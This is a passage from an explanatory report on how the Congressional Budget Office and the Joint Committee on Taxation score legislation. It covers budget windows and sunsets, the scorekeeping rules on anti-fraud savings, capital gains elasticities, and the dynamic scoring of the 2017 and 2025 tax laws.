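The total comes to between $2.0 trillion and $2.2 trillion, before interest. The Committee also pointed out that supporters had claimed about $450 billion of savings by measuring the bill against current policy, but had ignored the more than $700 billion in costs that the same approach would have added for the bill's own expiring provisions.

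Official estimates showed that the law would reduce deficits from 2027 on, but only if its temporary parts lapsed, according to the Tax Policy Center's *How did the TCJA affect the federal budget outlook?* (2024). The 2025 act instead permanently extended the expiring individual provisions, according to a CBO report quoted in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Even CBO Now Forecasts More Economic Growth* (2025).

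American Action Forum lists the new sunsets in the 2025 act. The deductions for tips, overtime pay and car loan interest last through 2028, as does a $6,000 deduction for older people. A higher cap on the deduction for state and local taxes lasts through 2029. The government will open savings accounts for children born from 2025 through 2028, but not for those born later. These end dates lowered the act's score under either baseline and kept most of the cost out of the later years that the Byrd rule tests.

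At Senator Merkley's request, CBO estimated a permanent version of the law at about $5 trillion, compared with $4.1 trillion for the law as written. The gap is wider by 2034, when the law as written adds $397 billion to the deficit and the permanent version adds $589 billion. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *What's In the One Big Beautiful Bill Act?* puts the permanent version at $5.5 trillion through 2034.

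The record since 2001 suggests that Congress will renew most of these provisions, so the larger figure is probably the better forecast, but it isn't a score of the bill that Congress passed. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the end dates change the estimate, but a member of Congress had to ask for the larger one.

### What CBO reports about later decades

CBO has to note in its cost estimates whether a bill would increase deficits in the decades after the window (Lynch 2019, *Long-Term Budgeting within the Congressional Budget Process*). To help the Senate apply its rule on long-term deficits, analysts check the four consecutive ten-year periods after the window.

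CBO usually gives a yes or no answer on whether a bill will increase deficits in the long run, as it did for the Senate's tax title in June 2025. This is reasonable because analysts can often tell whether a bill will raise or lower the deficit in thirty years, but not by how much. The drawback is that a "yes" doesn't distinguish a modest increase from an enormous one.

CBO also publishes a yearly outlook for the whole budget over 30 years, and the trustees of Social Security and Medicare make projections for 75 years. Congress can use these documents as a warning about where existing law is heading, but a drafter gets no credit in them for a bill whose benefits would arrive in year fifteen.

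Medical treatments that cost a lot once and then save money for decades are a hard case. After the November 2025 hearing, Representative Buddy Carter asked how CBO was adapting to cell and gene therapies that can last for many years or cure a disease. Suppose one such therapy costs the government $1 million per patient and saves $125,000 a year in other care, starting the year after treatment, so it pays for itself in eight years. If 1,000 patients receive it every year for ten years, the government spends $10 billion. But patients treated in year nine have only one year of savings inside the ten-year window, and those treated in year ten have none. The window captures about $5.6 billion in savings, so CBO would score the program as costing about $4.4 billion. If the savings last twenty years for each patient, the government eventually saves a net $15 billion, before discounting.

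CBO replied that it was building its capacity to analyze such therapies over various time spans. It had already described how it analyzes hepatitis C treatment and gene therapy for sickle cell disease, and had given estimates beyond ten years for proposals on anti-obesity drugs and cigarette taxes. If asked, and where practicable, it can use present value to show how much of the initial cost later savings would offset.

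The reply also described what such an estimate includes. Analysts add up the federal share of treatment costs, subtract any federal health spending that better health avoids, and then include the effects of people living longer. Survivors may pay more in taxes but will also collect more in benefits, so a successful cure can cost the government money overall. A longer window therefore doesn't guarantee that a good treatment will look cheap.

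### The case for a short window and the case against

The main argument for stopping at ten years is that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Lynch reports that in 2019 CBO projected federal debt would be 92 percent of GDP by 2029. By January 2025 it was projecting 100 percent by the end of that fiscal year, four years sooner. A pandemic and the laws Congress passed in response came between the two projections. Some of the error came from the economy, and some came from the rule that analysts assume Congress will not change the law. That assumption is even harder to believe over thirty years, and Auerbach argues that a window can be long enough to include years for which current legislation is essentially meaningless.

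Distant savings are also easy to promise. With a thirty-year window, Congress could cut taxes by $300 billion now, schedule a $300 billion increase for years 21 to 30, and call the bill paid for. Auerbach warns that a long window gives lawmakers credit for shifting burdens to the people the budget rules are supposed to protect. The increase might also never happen. Frenzel told the 2005 hearing that Congress waives, ignores or abandons its own limits whenever spending needs look compelling or tax cuts look irresistible.

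Enforcement also needs a definite end date, because reconciliation gives committees dollar targets over a fixed period. Any end date creates an incentive to time provisions around it, and a twenty-year window would probably produce bills with sunsets in year eighteen. Auerbach argues that a well-designed window would remove this incentive. Congress could, for example, give each later year slightly less weight, so that the weight never drops to zero all at once. Moving a payment by a year would then change a bill's score very little.

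On the other side, Sarin argues that the ten-year window puts investments in children at a disadvantage, because the children will not earn wages before the window ends. She says scoring can be "neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs" and sees the result as a bias against progressive policy.

The ten-year window favors policies that pay off early, whichever party supports them, and people with very different politics complain about it. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Budget Process Reform* objects that a short-term focus undervalues gradual cuts to health and retirement programs, especially cuts that spare current beneficiaries and so save little at first. As Republicans planned the 2017 tax overhaul, the Tax Foundation reported that some lawmakers wanted to change the budget rules so that tax cuts without offsets would not have to expire after ten years.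 A longer window would have done that by delaying the start of the Byrd rule's test on later deficits.

Children are still the hardest group to account for. A four-year-old who starts preschool in year one is fourteen when the ten-year window ends. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation notes recent calls for a window of twenty years or longer, but after twenty years that child is only twenty-four. Covering much of a working life would take thirty years or more, and CBO calls its own projections over that range "very uncertain." Even then, the preschool bill would look no cheaper unless analysts also counted the taxes on the child's higher earnings.

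## Deciding which effects count and how people will respond

A thirty-year window would let analysts count some of the taxes that a preschooler pays as an adult. The score would still leave out other benefits to the child, such as better health or higher after-tax pay, except where they change what the federal government spends or collects.

### Only federal money counts

CBO has to consider effects across the federal budget, so a score can include changes in spending on programs outside the bill. Suppose Congress spends $1 billion on nurses who visit diabetic patients at home, and the visits prevent hospital stays that would have cost Medicare $600 million. CBO would score the bill at $400 million. The score would not count the amputations patients avoided or any money their families saved.

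The limit also leaves out costs. If Congress ordered hospitals to provide the visits and pay the $1 billion themselves, CBO would score the bill as saving $600 million.

Sarin uses the child tax credit to show how much a score can omit. In 2020 the credit was worth up to $2,000 per child, but families who owed no income tax could receive at most $1,400. For 2021 only, Congress raised the maximum to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and made the full amount available to the poorest families. JCT staff estimated that this one-year expansion would cost $110 billion.

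Child poverty fell by 46 percent in 2021, to a record low of about 5 percent, and the Census Bureau named the larger child tax credit as a cause. Sarin cites one study in which the share of households without enough to eat fell by 26 percent, and another in which material hardship among low-income families fell by 17 percent. After the larger payments ended, child poverty more than doubled.

President Biden wanted to make the changes permanent. At the request of Kevin Brady, then the senior Republican on the House Ways and Means Committee, JCT staff estimated the cost at $1.25 trillion over ten years. They also predicted that people would work slightly less, and that the effect on the economy would add $113 billion to the cost. They said they had not modeled "any potential long-run benefits from a reduction in child poverty." Lawmakers who opposed the plan cited its cost and its effect on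 work, and the plan failed. Early research on the 2021 payments found no significant fall in employment, although some estimates for a permanent credit show a modest one.

Economists have tried to put a dollar figure on the missing benefits. Harry Holzer and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that child poverty costs the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP a year, through lower productivity, more crime and worse health. But they couldn't separate the effect of low income from the effects of poor children's families, schools and neighborhoods, so their figure doesn't show how much a larger tax credit would recover. Even a perfect estimate would barely change a ten-year score, because most of the losses fall on people rather than the Treasury, and most come decades later.

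Sarin calls scorekeeping "cost-benefit analysis without the benefit analysis" and argues that it favors smaller government. The description is fair, but scores also leave out the benefits of policies that conservatives like, so the bias is mostly against anything that costs money, whoever proposes it. The score of a tax cut shows the revenue lost but not what taxpayers do with the money, and the score of a new warship doesn't show what it adds to national defense.

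Adding the benefits to the score would require a price for each year a child spends out of poverty, and people who agree on all the facts would disagree about that price. A more modest change would be to report the other effects beside the cost, each in its own units. JCT already publishes tables showing how some tax bills affect different income groups, though it didn't include one in its analysis of the permanent credit. The Budget Lab at Yale, which Sarin helps lead, estimated that 82 percent of today's parents would gain from an expanded credit in its first year and 98 percent at some point within five years. A quarter of adults who aren't parents now would also gain within five years, presumably because many of them will have children.

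### Savings that analysts expect but don't count

Even some effects on the federal budget don't count, because of 16 scorekeeping guidelines that the House and Senate Budget Committees, CBO and the White House's OMB developed together. According to Hall's *Beyond Dynamic Scoring* (2024), scorekeepers first published the guidelines with the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 to make estimates consistent and reduce political influence over methods. The act required them to review the guidelines every year, and they can change one only by unanimous agreement. Hall, who directed CBO from 2015 to 2019, says the group held no meetings in that time and, to his knowledge, has held none since.

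Guidelines 3 and 14 restrict how analysts score spending on program integrity, which is work to prevent fraud, waste and mistaken payments. Guideline 14 covers bills that provide mandatory money for running a program. Analysts count the money as a cost but can't count any extra revenue or lower mandatory spending that results. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) $79.6 billion. CBO expected this to bring in about $180.4 billion in additional taxes by 2031, mostly through better enforcement, but it could report that figure only as a note beside the score, so for budget enforcement the provision counted as adding $79.6 billion to the deficit.

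Guideline 14 doesn't apply when Congress takes such money away, so analysts would then count the lost taxes in full. Using CBO's 2022 figures, and supposing that Congress took back all the money before the IRS spent any, the two bills would score like this:

| | Spending | Taxes collected | Deficit in the score | Deficit CBO would expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress gives the IRS the money | Up $79.6 billion | Up $180.4 billion, not counted | Up $79.6 billion | Down $100.8 billion |
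| Congress takes it all back | Down $79.6 billion | Down $180.4 billion, counted | Up $100.8 billion | Up $100.8 billion |

Both bills score as making the deficit worse, which can't be true of a policy and its exact reversal.

Congress often funds anti-fraud staff through annual spending bills, but much of the fraud is in mandatory programs such as Medicare. Under Guideline 3, if one of these bills changes only the amount that an existing anti-fraud program receives, analysts ignore the effect on mandatory spending. The main federal program against health care fraud, the Health Care Fraud and Abuse Control program, spent about $1.4 billion in 2014, or about 0.2 percent of what the government spent on the benefits it protects, according to CBO's *How Initiatives to Reduce Fraud in Federal Health Care Programs*. At the time, CBO expected each additional dollar to save about $1.50. By that estimate,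 an extra $100 million would have saved about $150 million over several years, but analysts would have counted only the $100 million cost. They would also have ignored the extra fraud from a cut to the program, and counted the cut purely as a saving.

### Why the rule exists

In 2014 CBO explained that these rules exist largely "to avoid crediting uncertain potential savings as offsets against very certain up-front spending." Suppose a bill spends $1 billion on auditors and $9 billion on a new benefit, and its sponsors promise that the auditors will save $10 billion. If the promised savings count, the bill's estimated net cost is zero. If the auditors then save only $2 billion, the bill adds $8 billion to the deficit, and people already depend on the benefit. Such a promise is also hard to check afterward, because nobody can observe the fraud that would have happened without the auditors.

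This is a good argument for caution, but analysts routinely deal with uncertain savings. Hall compares anti-fraud work with preventive medicine. When Congress pays for vaccinations or screening, CBO estimates both the cost and the later savings on treatment. It also reports that about 80 percent of preventive services have been found to raise overall health spending, so analysts can consider savings without accepting every promise. CBO even counts some savings from fighting fraud. It credited about $6 billion in savings to parts of the 2010 health law that changed anti-fraud rules, but gave no credit for additional money to enforce the rules. Savings from rule changes and from enforcement are both uncertain, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why CBO treats them differently.

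Congress has worked around the guidelines without changing them. When it has capped annual spending, it has often exempted a set amount of anti-fraud money. The caps in force from 2012 to 2021 allowed about $14 billion in such exemptions. Hall calls the exemptions incomplete because they let an agency spend more but give Congress no credit for the savings, and they do nothing to discourage cuts to anti-fraud funding.

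He proposes dropping guideline 14 and closing the gap in guideline 3. Arnold Ventures makes a narrower proposal in *AV Recommends Ways to Improve the Congressional Budget Office*. In 2024 it asked the House Budget Committee to let cost estimates include projected savings when there is strong reason to expect them.

Changing only guideline 14 would open a loophole. Suppose Congress cut the IRS's annual appropriation by $1 billion and replaced it with $1 billion of mandatory money, leaving the agency's budget unchanged. Under guideline 3, analysts would count the cut as saving $1 billion and ignore the lost taxes. Without guideline 14, they would count the replacement as costing $1 billion and raising perhaps $2.5 billion. Congress would have $2.5 billion to spend elsewhere, even though the IRS had no extra money to hire auditors. If analysts also had to count the taxes lost through the cut,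 as Hall wants, the two changes would cancel out.

### The Anti-Fraud Fund Act

In July 2026, House Republicans Jodey Arrington, who chairs the Budget Committee, and Blake Moore introduced a bill that showed both the problem with the rule and the reason for it. The bill would give the health care fraud program $7 billion a year from 2027 through 2030, or $28 billion in all. The House Budget Committee (2026) said CBO had preliminarily estimated net savings of at least $168 billion over ten years, a return of about seven dollars for each dollar spent.

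CBO hasn't published that estimate. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Health Fraud Bill Would Save $168 Billion* (2026) supports the bill but notes that a return of seven to one is much higher than past estimates, and asks for more information about it. If the $28 billion earned the $1.50 per dollar that CBO expected in 2014, the net savings would be $14 billion, one-twelfth of what the sponsors claim. Fraud and the tools for finding it may have changed a lot since 2014, but the gap also shows how much the assumed return can change an estimate of this kind.

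In November, CBO released slides on how it models extra money for the program. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $168 Billion the Budget Rules Won't Let Anyone Spend* (2026), CBO estimates in the slides that the first additional dollar would return more than ten dollars, and that returns would fall as funding grows. CBO also cites guideline 14 and says it would report the savings as "nonscorable". An official score of the bill would therefore probably show a cost of $28 billion and list the savings separately.

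Republicans had been looking for money. In April the House Budget Committee promoted an op-ed arguing that a crackdown on fraud could offset the cost of the Iran war, and in July the House adopted a $95 billion budget resolution without any offsetting cuts. The guidelines are meant to prevent Congress from using expected fraud savings to pay for a war, since the war would cost the same even if the savings never arrived. But it is also odd for Congress to treat a program as an expense when its own analysts expect it to pay for itself several times over. Democrats had the same complaint about the IRS money in 2022.

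The best answer is probably to count a cautious share of the savings, based on past results, and check the estimate later. Analysts would then have to estimate how people who cheat will respond to a greater chance of getting caught, which the guidelines now let them leave out of the score. Such estimates can differ widely. For the IRS money, CBO expected about $180 billion in revenue, the Treasury about $400 billion, and Sarin and the economist Mark Mazur between $560 billion and nearly $1 trillion.

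Much of the gap comes from deterrence, the extra tax people pay because an audit has become more likely. Sarin calculates that if deterrence brings in three dollars for every dollar collected directly, an $80 billion investment raises more than eight times CBO's figure in its first decade. She also disputes CBO's assumption that each additional dollar for enforcement brings in much less than the one before. The IRS has fewer revenue agents than at any time since the Second World War and audits hardly any partnerships, so she thinks there is still plenty of unpaid tax that would be easy to collect.

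### Predicting what people will do

Analysts have to make similar predictions in most scores, often with little evidence. CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2020 bill about an education benefit that service members had to pay into. They had to decide soon after starting basic training whether to enroll, and some may have enrolled only to avoid missing the chance. The bill gave them more time to decide. With limited information from federal agencies, CBO estimated that 75 percent would still pay in and 25 percent would not.

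Analysts also have to predict how government agencies will read a law. A 2019 bill said that the Indian Health Service was responsible for treating Native Americans held in certain jails, wherever they came from. The agency thought this could require many more clinic hours and staff. After consulting committee staff and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, CBO concluded that the bill would only settle which clinic had to treat whom and would have no significant cost. If CBO had accepted the agency's reading, it would have estimated a higher cost.

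Behavior matters most when people can easily avoid a tax, and the tax on capital gains is one of the easiest to avoid legally. A capital gain is the profit from selling something, such as shares, for more than it cost, and the owner owes tax only when they sell. Someone who bought a share for $1 and sells it for $300 owes tax on $299. If the owner keeps the share until death, nobody pays tax on that $299, because the law treats the heirs as if they had bought the share for $300. So when the rate goes up, owners can respond by waiting to sell.

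### Capital gains, one elasticity at a time

Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. If the elasticity of capital gains is 0.7, a one percent rise in the tax rate makes people report 0.7 percent less in gains. The elasticity is actually negative, but the minus sign is left out for simplicity. The percentages are relative to the rate itself, so raising the tax from 20 percent to 25 percent is a 25 percent increase.

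Suppose people sell assets with $1.25 trillion of gains each year and pay 20 percent of those gains in tax, or $250 billion. Congress then raises the rate to 25 percent.

- If nobody changes their behavior, the tax brings in $312.5 billion, a gain of $62.5 billion.
- With an elasticity of 0.7, gains fall by 17.5 percent to about $1.03 trillion. The tax brings in about $258 billion, a gain of only $8 billion.
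- With an elasticity of 0.9, gains fall by 22.5 percent to about $969 billion. The tax brings in about $242 billion, a loss of $8 billion.

A bigger increase can lose money even with an elasticity of 0.7. If Congress doubled the rate to 40 percent, gains would fall by 70 percent to $375 billion, and the tax would bring in only $150 billion. This arithmetic is crude, because real taxpayers face different rates and respond differently, but it shows why a small change in the elasticity can eliminate most of the revenue.

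In 2021 JCT staff estimated that a proposal to raise the top rate on long-term capital gains and certain dividends to 25 percent would bring in $123.4 billion over ten years. Sarin ran the same increase through the Budget Lab's tax model several times, changing only the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Revenue over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 (nobody responds) | $557.5 billion |
| 0.22 | $409.1 billion |
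| 0.47 | $250.3 billion |
| 0.64 | $147.7 billion |
| 0.68 | $124.2 billion |
| 0.72 | $100.9 billion |
| 0.9 | Loses $1.1 billion |

The 0.68 result is almost the same as JCT's score, which is consistent with Sarin's statement that JCT uses about 0.7. But the match is partly luck, because her table covers 2024 to 2033 and JCT scored the proposal in 2021.

The 0.7 comes from research that scorekeepers helped produce. Tim Dowd, Robert McClelland and Athiphat Muthitacharoen followed a group of taxpayers from 1999 to 2008 and estimated an elasticity of 0.72. Thomas Barthold, a JCT director, has described the staff's analysis as based on "middle-of-the-road economic work", and 0.7 fits that description. JCT varies the elasticity with the type of asset and the period a proposal covers.

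In a 2022 paper, Sarin and the economists Lawrence Summers, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick argued that many existing estimates, including those JCT relies on, are probably too high. They noted that in recent years more than half of capital gains have come through businesses that pass their profits on to their owners, who can't choose when that happens. They also argued that older studies look mainly at the first year or two after a tax rate changes. Many of the sales that people put off in those years will happen a few years later, still inside the budget window, so the government will still collect the tax.

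Later research by scorekeepers gives them some support. Dowd and McClelland updated the earlier study in 2024, allowing people longer to respond, and preferred an elasticity of 0.6. Going by Sarin's table, that change would raise the revenue from about $100 billion to roughly $170 billion. But another study by the same pair found a higher long-term elasticity. It looked at gains around 2012, when taxpayers could see a rate increase coming, and found a response of 0.47 in the short term and 0.79 in the long term. Dowd and Zach Richards have also warned against using an elasticity measured in one setting to decide which tax rate would raise the most money in general.

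Sarin doesn't claim to know the true figure, and the evidence doesn't favor her side strongly enough to make JCT's choice unreasonable. Better data should narrow the disagreement, because how people respond is an empirical question. But their response depends partly on the rest of the tax code. If Congress also made heirs pay tax on gains from before they inherited, holding an asset until death would no longer eliminate the tax on its gain, and fewer owners would wait. An elasticity measured under today's law could then be too high.

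Until the evidence improves, analysts have to choose how to handle uncertainty. For capital gains they use a middle figure, which treats guessing too high and too low as equally bad. For anti-fraud spending, the guidelines require them to use zero, which treats overestimating savings as much worse than underestimating them. If they scored a capital gains tax increase as cautiously as they score spending on IRS audits, they would assume it raised nothing. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a tax rate changes what people owe, while an audit only helps collect it. But evidence about taxpayers can't show how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

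### One number or a range

CBO gives a single number because Congress's budget rules use dollar amounts, and a small change in the elasticity can decide whether a bill complies with them. Suppose a committee had to raise $120 billion from the capital gains increase. The increase would raise $124.2 billion with an elasticity of 0.68 but only $100.9 billion with 0.72. Published estimates of the elasticity differ by far more than that, but somebody still has to rule on whether the committee met its target.

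Aiming for the middle of the likely outcomes requires care when a few cost much more than the rest. For a 2023 rail safety bill, CBO estimated the federal cost of helping communities respond to hazardous material spills. It assumed about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. It expected most spills to cost less than the average and the worst to cost several times more. One disaster could make a year's cost far higher than the estimate without showing that the estimate was wrong.

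In 2014, Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO before Hall, gave another reason for avoiding ranges. When the agency published them, he wrote, people quoted whichever end suited them, which made the debate more confusing. CBO had limited ability to correct them. He still thought ranges had some value, and said the agency was working out how to help legislators use them.

The campaign for the Anti-Fraud Fund Act supports his point. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, estimates in *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. In September 2026 the House Budget Committee cited GAO when it put the losses at "upwards of $500 billion a year". The committee's summary of the bill didn't mention the low end of the range, which is less than half that figure.

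Sarin argues that a single number creates false certainty. Legislators and reporters repeat $123.4 billion as if it were a fact about the tax, and few of them learn that a slightly different elasticity would have produced a very different estimate. She thinks ranges would help people see how sensitive an estimate is to its assumptions, and might encourage them to look beyond the score. Ranges could also improve the bills. If drafters knew that the revenue from a capital gains tax increase depended mostly on how many owners held their assets until death, they would have a reason to change how the law treats inherited gains in the same bill.

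Elmendorf is right that people will quote whichever end of a range suits them, but with a single number they can still pick a favorable baseline or cite an outside estimate. A range at least puts both ends in the same document, where a reporter can find the one a politician left out.

CBO could keep a single number for enforcing budget rules and publish a short table beside it showing how the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions. It did something similar in 2022, when it listed the expected revenue from the IRS funding next to a score that excluded that revenue. A table for a capital gains tax increase might show revenue at elasticities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Analysts would still have to decide which assumptions were reasonable to include, and a table that stopped at 0.7 would make the tax increase look like a much safer source of revenue than one that went up to 0.9.

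## Deciding whether the economy may change: the dispute over dynamic scoring

Conventional estimates leave out anything that would change the size of the economy. When analysts score a higher tax on capital gains, they allow for owners who put off selling, but not for people who save less because of the tax or companies that then build fewer factories, even if they think both are likely. Dynamic scoring would include these effects in the official score. Republicans have pressed for it since the 1990s, mostly because they expected it to make tax cuts look cheaper. It did in 2017, but in 2025 it made a bill that extended many of the same tax cuts look more expensive.

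### What a conventional estimate holds fixed

In a conventional estimate, analysts assume that a bill will not change nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value at current prices of everything the country produces in a year. They still count responses that leave that total unchanged, such as people signing up for a more generous benefit or taxpayers claiming different deductions. They leave out changes in how much people work, save and invest, in productivity, and in total demand for goods and services. News reports often get this wrong. Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides*, for example, told readers that static scoring, another name for the conventional method, "assumes that behavior does not change in response to the policy."

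Suppose Congress makes a housing benefit more generous, and a cashier claims it and cuts her hours. A conventional score includes her benefit but not the taxes she stops paying on her lost wages. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) point out in *Dynamic Scoring* that economists see no fundamental difference between these two responses, claiming the benefit and working less. Elmendorf is the former CBO director who was wary of publishing ranges, and Glenn Hubbard was George W. Bush's chief economic adviser.

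They also distinguish dynamic scoring from dynamic analysis, which reports the same economic effects alongside the official score. CBO and JCT have published a fair number of dynamic analyses, but the press and Congress focus mostly on the official score.

### How analysts build a dynamic estimate

Analysts first estimate the bill's direct effects on work, saving, investment and productivity in each year, which again requires elasticities. A tax cut on wages encourages people to work more because each extra hour pays better, but it also lets them earn the same income in fewer hours. In 2012 CBO reviewed the research on both responses and published low, central and high elasticities for them, with separate figures for a household's main and second earners.

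Next, analysts put these effects into a model of the whole economy. CBO has a growth model, in which output depends on labor, capital and productivity. It has another model of how far extra spending raises output in the short run, when workers and machines may be idle, and a smaller model that combines the two. JCT staff use three models, including one that tracks overlapping generations as they plan their working lives and retirement. The staff weight the models differently for different bills, so the choice of weights is a judgment too.

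Finally, analysts work out how the change in the economy affects the budget. According to CBO (2026), federal revenue is about 17.5 percent of GDP. Suppose a tax cut costs $300 billion a year and makes a $30 trillion economy 0.5 percent larger. If the government collects 17.5 percent of the extra $150 billion in output, it gets back about $26 billion, or 9 percent of the cost. The economy would have to be 5.7 percent larger for the tax cut to pay for itself.

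The answer also depends on how Congress pays for the bill. When the government borrows more, it competes with private companies for savings, which pushes up interest rates and prevents some private investment. The government also pays more interest on its existing debt as it replaces old bonds with new ones. In 2021 CBO estimated that the economic effects of extra infrastructure spending would reduce its cost by about a third if Congress paid for it by cutting programs that weren't investments, and increase its cost by about a fourth if Congress borrowed the money. On those figures, $100 billion of roads would end up costing about $67 billion in the first case and about $125 billion in the second.

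Over longer periods, growth estimates depend partly on how analysts expect Congress to control the debt. Debt can't outgrow the economy forever, so at some point Congress would have to raise taxes or cut spending. An analyst who expects higher taxes on work will probably predict less growth than one who expects lower benefits, but CBO and JCT aren't supposed to predict future laws. Elmendorf and colleagues think that for most bills over the next few decades, analysts can avoid the question of how Congress would respond, or answer it fairly neutrally.

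### How the House came to require it

Republicans made dynamic scoring a cause after they won both chambers of Congress in 1994. In a published comment on a paper by Elmendorf and colleagues, Deborah Lucas recalls that it was one of the first issues she faced as CBO's chief economist. Her director, Dan Crippen, whom a Republican Congress had appointed, strongly opposed dynamic scoring. Its main supporters at the time were Republicans who thought scores overstated the cost of tax cuts by ignoring growth.

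House Republicans wrote the requirement into the chamber's rules in 2015. Democrats dropped it after taking over the House in 2019, and Republicans restored it in 2023. The current version, clause 8 of Rule XIII, applies to "major" legislation. A bill is major if it reaches the threshold that Hadley described, 0.25 percent of GDP in any year, or if one of a few congressional leaders designates it. That is about $70 billion to $100 billion, depending on the year. The threshold counts gross effects, so a bill that cut taxes by $60 billion and spending by $60 billion would reach it without changing the deficit.

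Analysts must include the economic effects only "to the extent practicable", and few bills are large enough for the rule to matter. Elmendorf and colleagues checked roughly 2,700 CBO estimates published between 2019 and January 2024 and found that very few reached the threshold. The Senate has no matching rule.

### Four tax bills, and what revenue did next

JCT staff have published both kinds of estimate for several large tax bills. Elmendorf and colleagues compare four of them.

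| Bill | Years | Conventional cost | Dynamic cost | Share of cost offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Relief Extension Act of 2015 | 2016–2025 | $97 billion | $87 billion | 10% |
| Permanent bonus depreciation (faster write-offs for business investment), 2015 | 2016–2025 | $281 billion | $267 billion | 5% |
| Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 | 2018–2027 | $1,456 billion | $1,071 billion | 26% |
| Protecting Family and Small Business Tax Cuts Act of 2018 | 2019–2028 | $631 billion | $545 billion | 14% |

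JCT staff estimated that all four bills would cost less when the estimates included effects on the economy, but that none would come close to paying for itself. Both results were useful to Congress, where some members thought the growth effects were huge and others thought they were negligible.

In *Has TCJA Paid For Itself?* (2025), the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) tried to check these predictions against the revenue the government collected after 2017. In April 2018, CBO projected $27.0 trillion of revenue for fiscal years 2018 through 2024. That projection already included $1.8 trillion of lost revenue from the tax cuts and almost $400 billion of extra revenue from the growth CBO expected them to cause. The government collected $28.5 trillion, and some supporters of the law took the extra $1.5 trillion as evidence that it had largely or fully paid for itself.

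About $1 trillion of the extra revenue came from inflation, since prices rose by 25 percent over the period instead of the projected 16 percent. That leaves about $480 billion, but revenue in 2022 alone was $576 billion above the projection after adjusting for inflation. A burst of price increases, a boom in asset sales the year before and the recovery from the pandemic caused that surge, which was gone by 2023. In the other six years combined, revenue was about $100 billion below the projection.

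That is what one would expect if the growth effects were about as modest as CBO assumed. It is a weak test, though, because between 2018 and 2024 the country went through a pandemic, a recession, higher tariffs and a surge in immigration, and nobody can observe the revenue the old tax law would have raised. The figures are much better evidence against the claim that the law paid for itself than for any exact estimate of its growth effects.

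### Why the 2025 estimate went up

The House passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on May 22, 2025. Under the conventional estimate, the bill would have added $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. It was major legislation under the House rule, but CBO and JCT needed more time for the dynamic estimate, as CBO explained in a notice reprinted in beSpacific's *H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. They published the dynamic estimate on June 17, almost four weeks after the vote. It showed a $2.8 trillion increase in deficits, according to Hussein and Mascaro (2025, *Congressional Budget Office digs further into 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

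CBO expected the bill to make real GDP, which excludes price changes, 0.5 percent higher over the decade, or about 0.04 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to American Action Forum's *CBO's Dynamic Score of the OBBBA*. That growth would lower deficits by $85 billion, according to CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*. But the bill would also raise interest rates, which would add $441 billion in interest on debt the government already expected to have. Subtracting $85 billion from $2.4 trillion and adding $441 billion gives about $2.8 trillion.

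CBO expected the rate on ten-year Treasury notes to be only 0.14 percentage points higher on average. But on today's federal debt of about $30 trillion, that would add $42 billion a year in interest, or $420 billion over a decade. (The real calculation is messier, because the Treasury pays the new rate only as old debt falls due, while the total debt keeps growing.) In 1976, when debt was about 27 percent of GDP instead of roughly 100 percent, the same rise in rates would have cost about a quarter as much relative to the economy. The dynamic score of a tax cut therefore depends partly on how much earlier Congresses borrowed.

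With interest on the bill's own new borrowing, which scores usually leave out, the totals are $3.0 trillion and $3.4 trillion.

CBO published a dynamic estimate of the final law in February 2026, seven months after the president signed it. CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* reports that through 2034, economic growth would reduce the law's cost by $280 billion and higher interest rates would add $405 billion. Together these effects raise the total, including interest on new borrowing, from $4.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion. The $4.7 trillion in the title is the cost through 2035.

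Other forecasters disagree about the size of the economic effects, and even about whether they raise or lower the law's cost. CRFB compares CBO's figure with estimates from three research groups that model taxes (the Tax Policy Center, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the Budget Lab at Yale), the Tax Foundation, and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers.

| Forecaster | What economic effects do to the cost through 2034 |
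|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | Lower it by $2.1 trillion |
| Tax Foundation | Lower it by $1 trillion |
| Tax Policy Center | Raise it by $100 billion |
| CBO | Raise it by $125 billion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (without interest) | Raise it by $420 billion |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Raise it by $1.6 trillion |

The Tax Foundation leaves out the effect of extra debt on interest rates and growth. If CBO had left out the higher interest costs, its own estimate would also have shown a saving.

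### The White House's growth claims

The president's Council of Economic Advisers was much more optimistic than CBO. Its paper *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), whose title includes the phrase "Historic Prosperity and Deficit Reduction", credits the legislation with averting a $4 trillion tax increase. The council projected that GDP would be 4.6 to 4.9 percent higher, according to Fox Business, while CBO's average for the final law was 0.7 percent. On the rough arithmetic above, an economy 4.7 percent larger would bring in about $250 billion more revenue a year, which would cover much of the cost of the tax cuts. CRFB calls the council's estimate "far outside of the mainstream".

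The administration also expected growth to average 3.0 percent a year under its whole program, compared with a trend of 1.8 percent. After ten years, the faster rate would make the economy about 12 percent larger. American Action Forum's *Misunderstanding CBO* tests this forecast against the historical record. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who wrote it, went straight from the Bush White House to running CBO, so he is unlikely to be hostile to Republican economics. Since the administration had no plan to make the labor force grow faster, productivity growth would have to rise by 1.2 percentage points. Holtz-Eakin compared every ten-year average with the one that followed it and found a jump that large only six times, or 2.7 percent of the time, and never in this century.

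The comparisons overlap, so the six cases may come from a single episode, and 2.7 percent is less precise than it sounds. An unusual event can still happen, but a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one, with an effect much larger than most economists find from tax changes of this kind.

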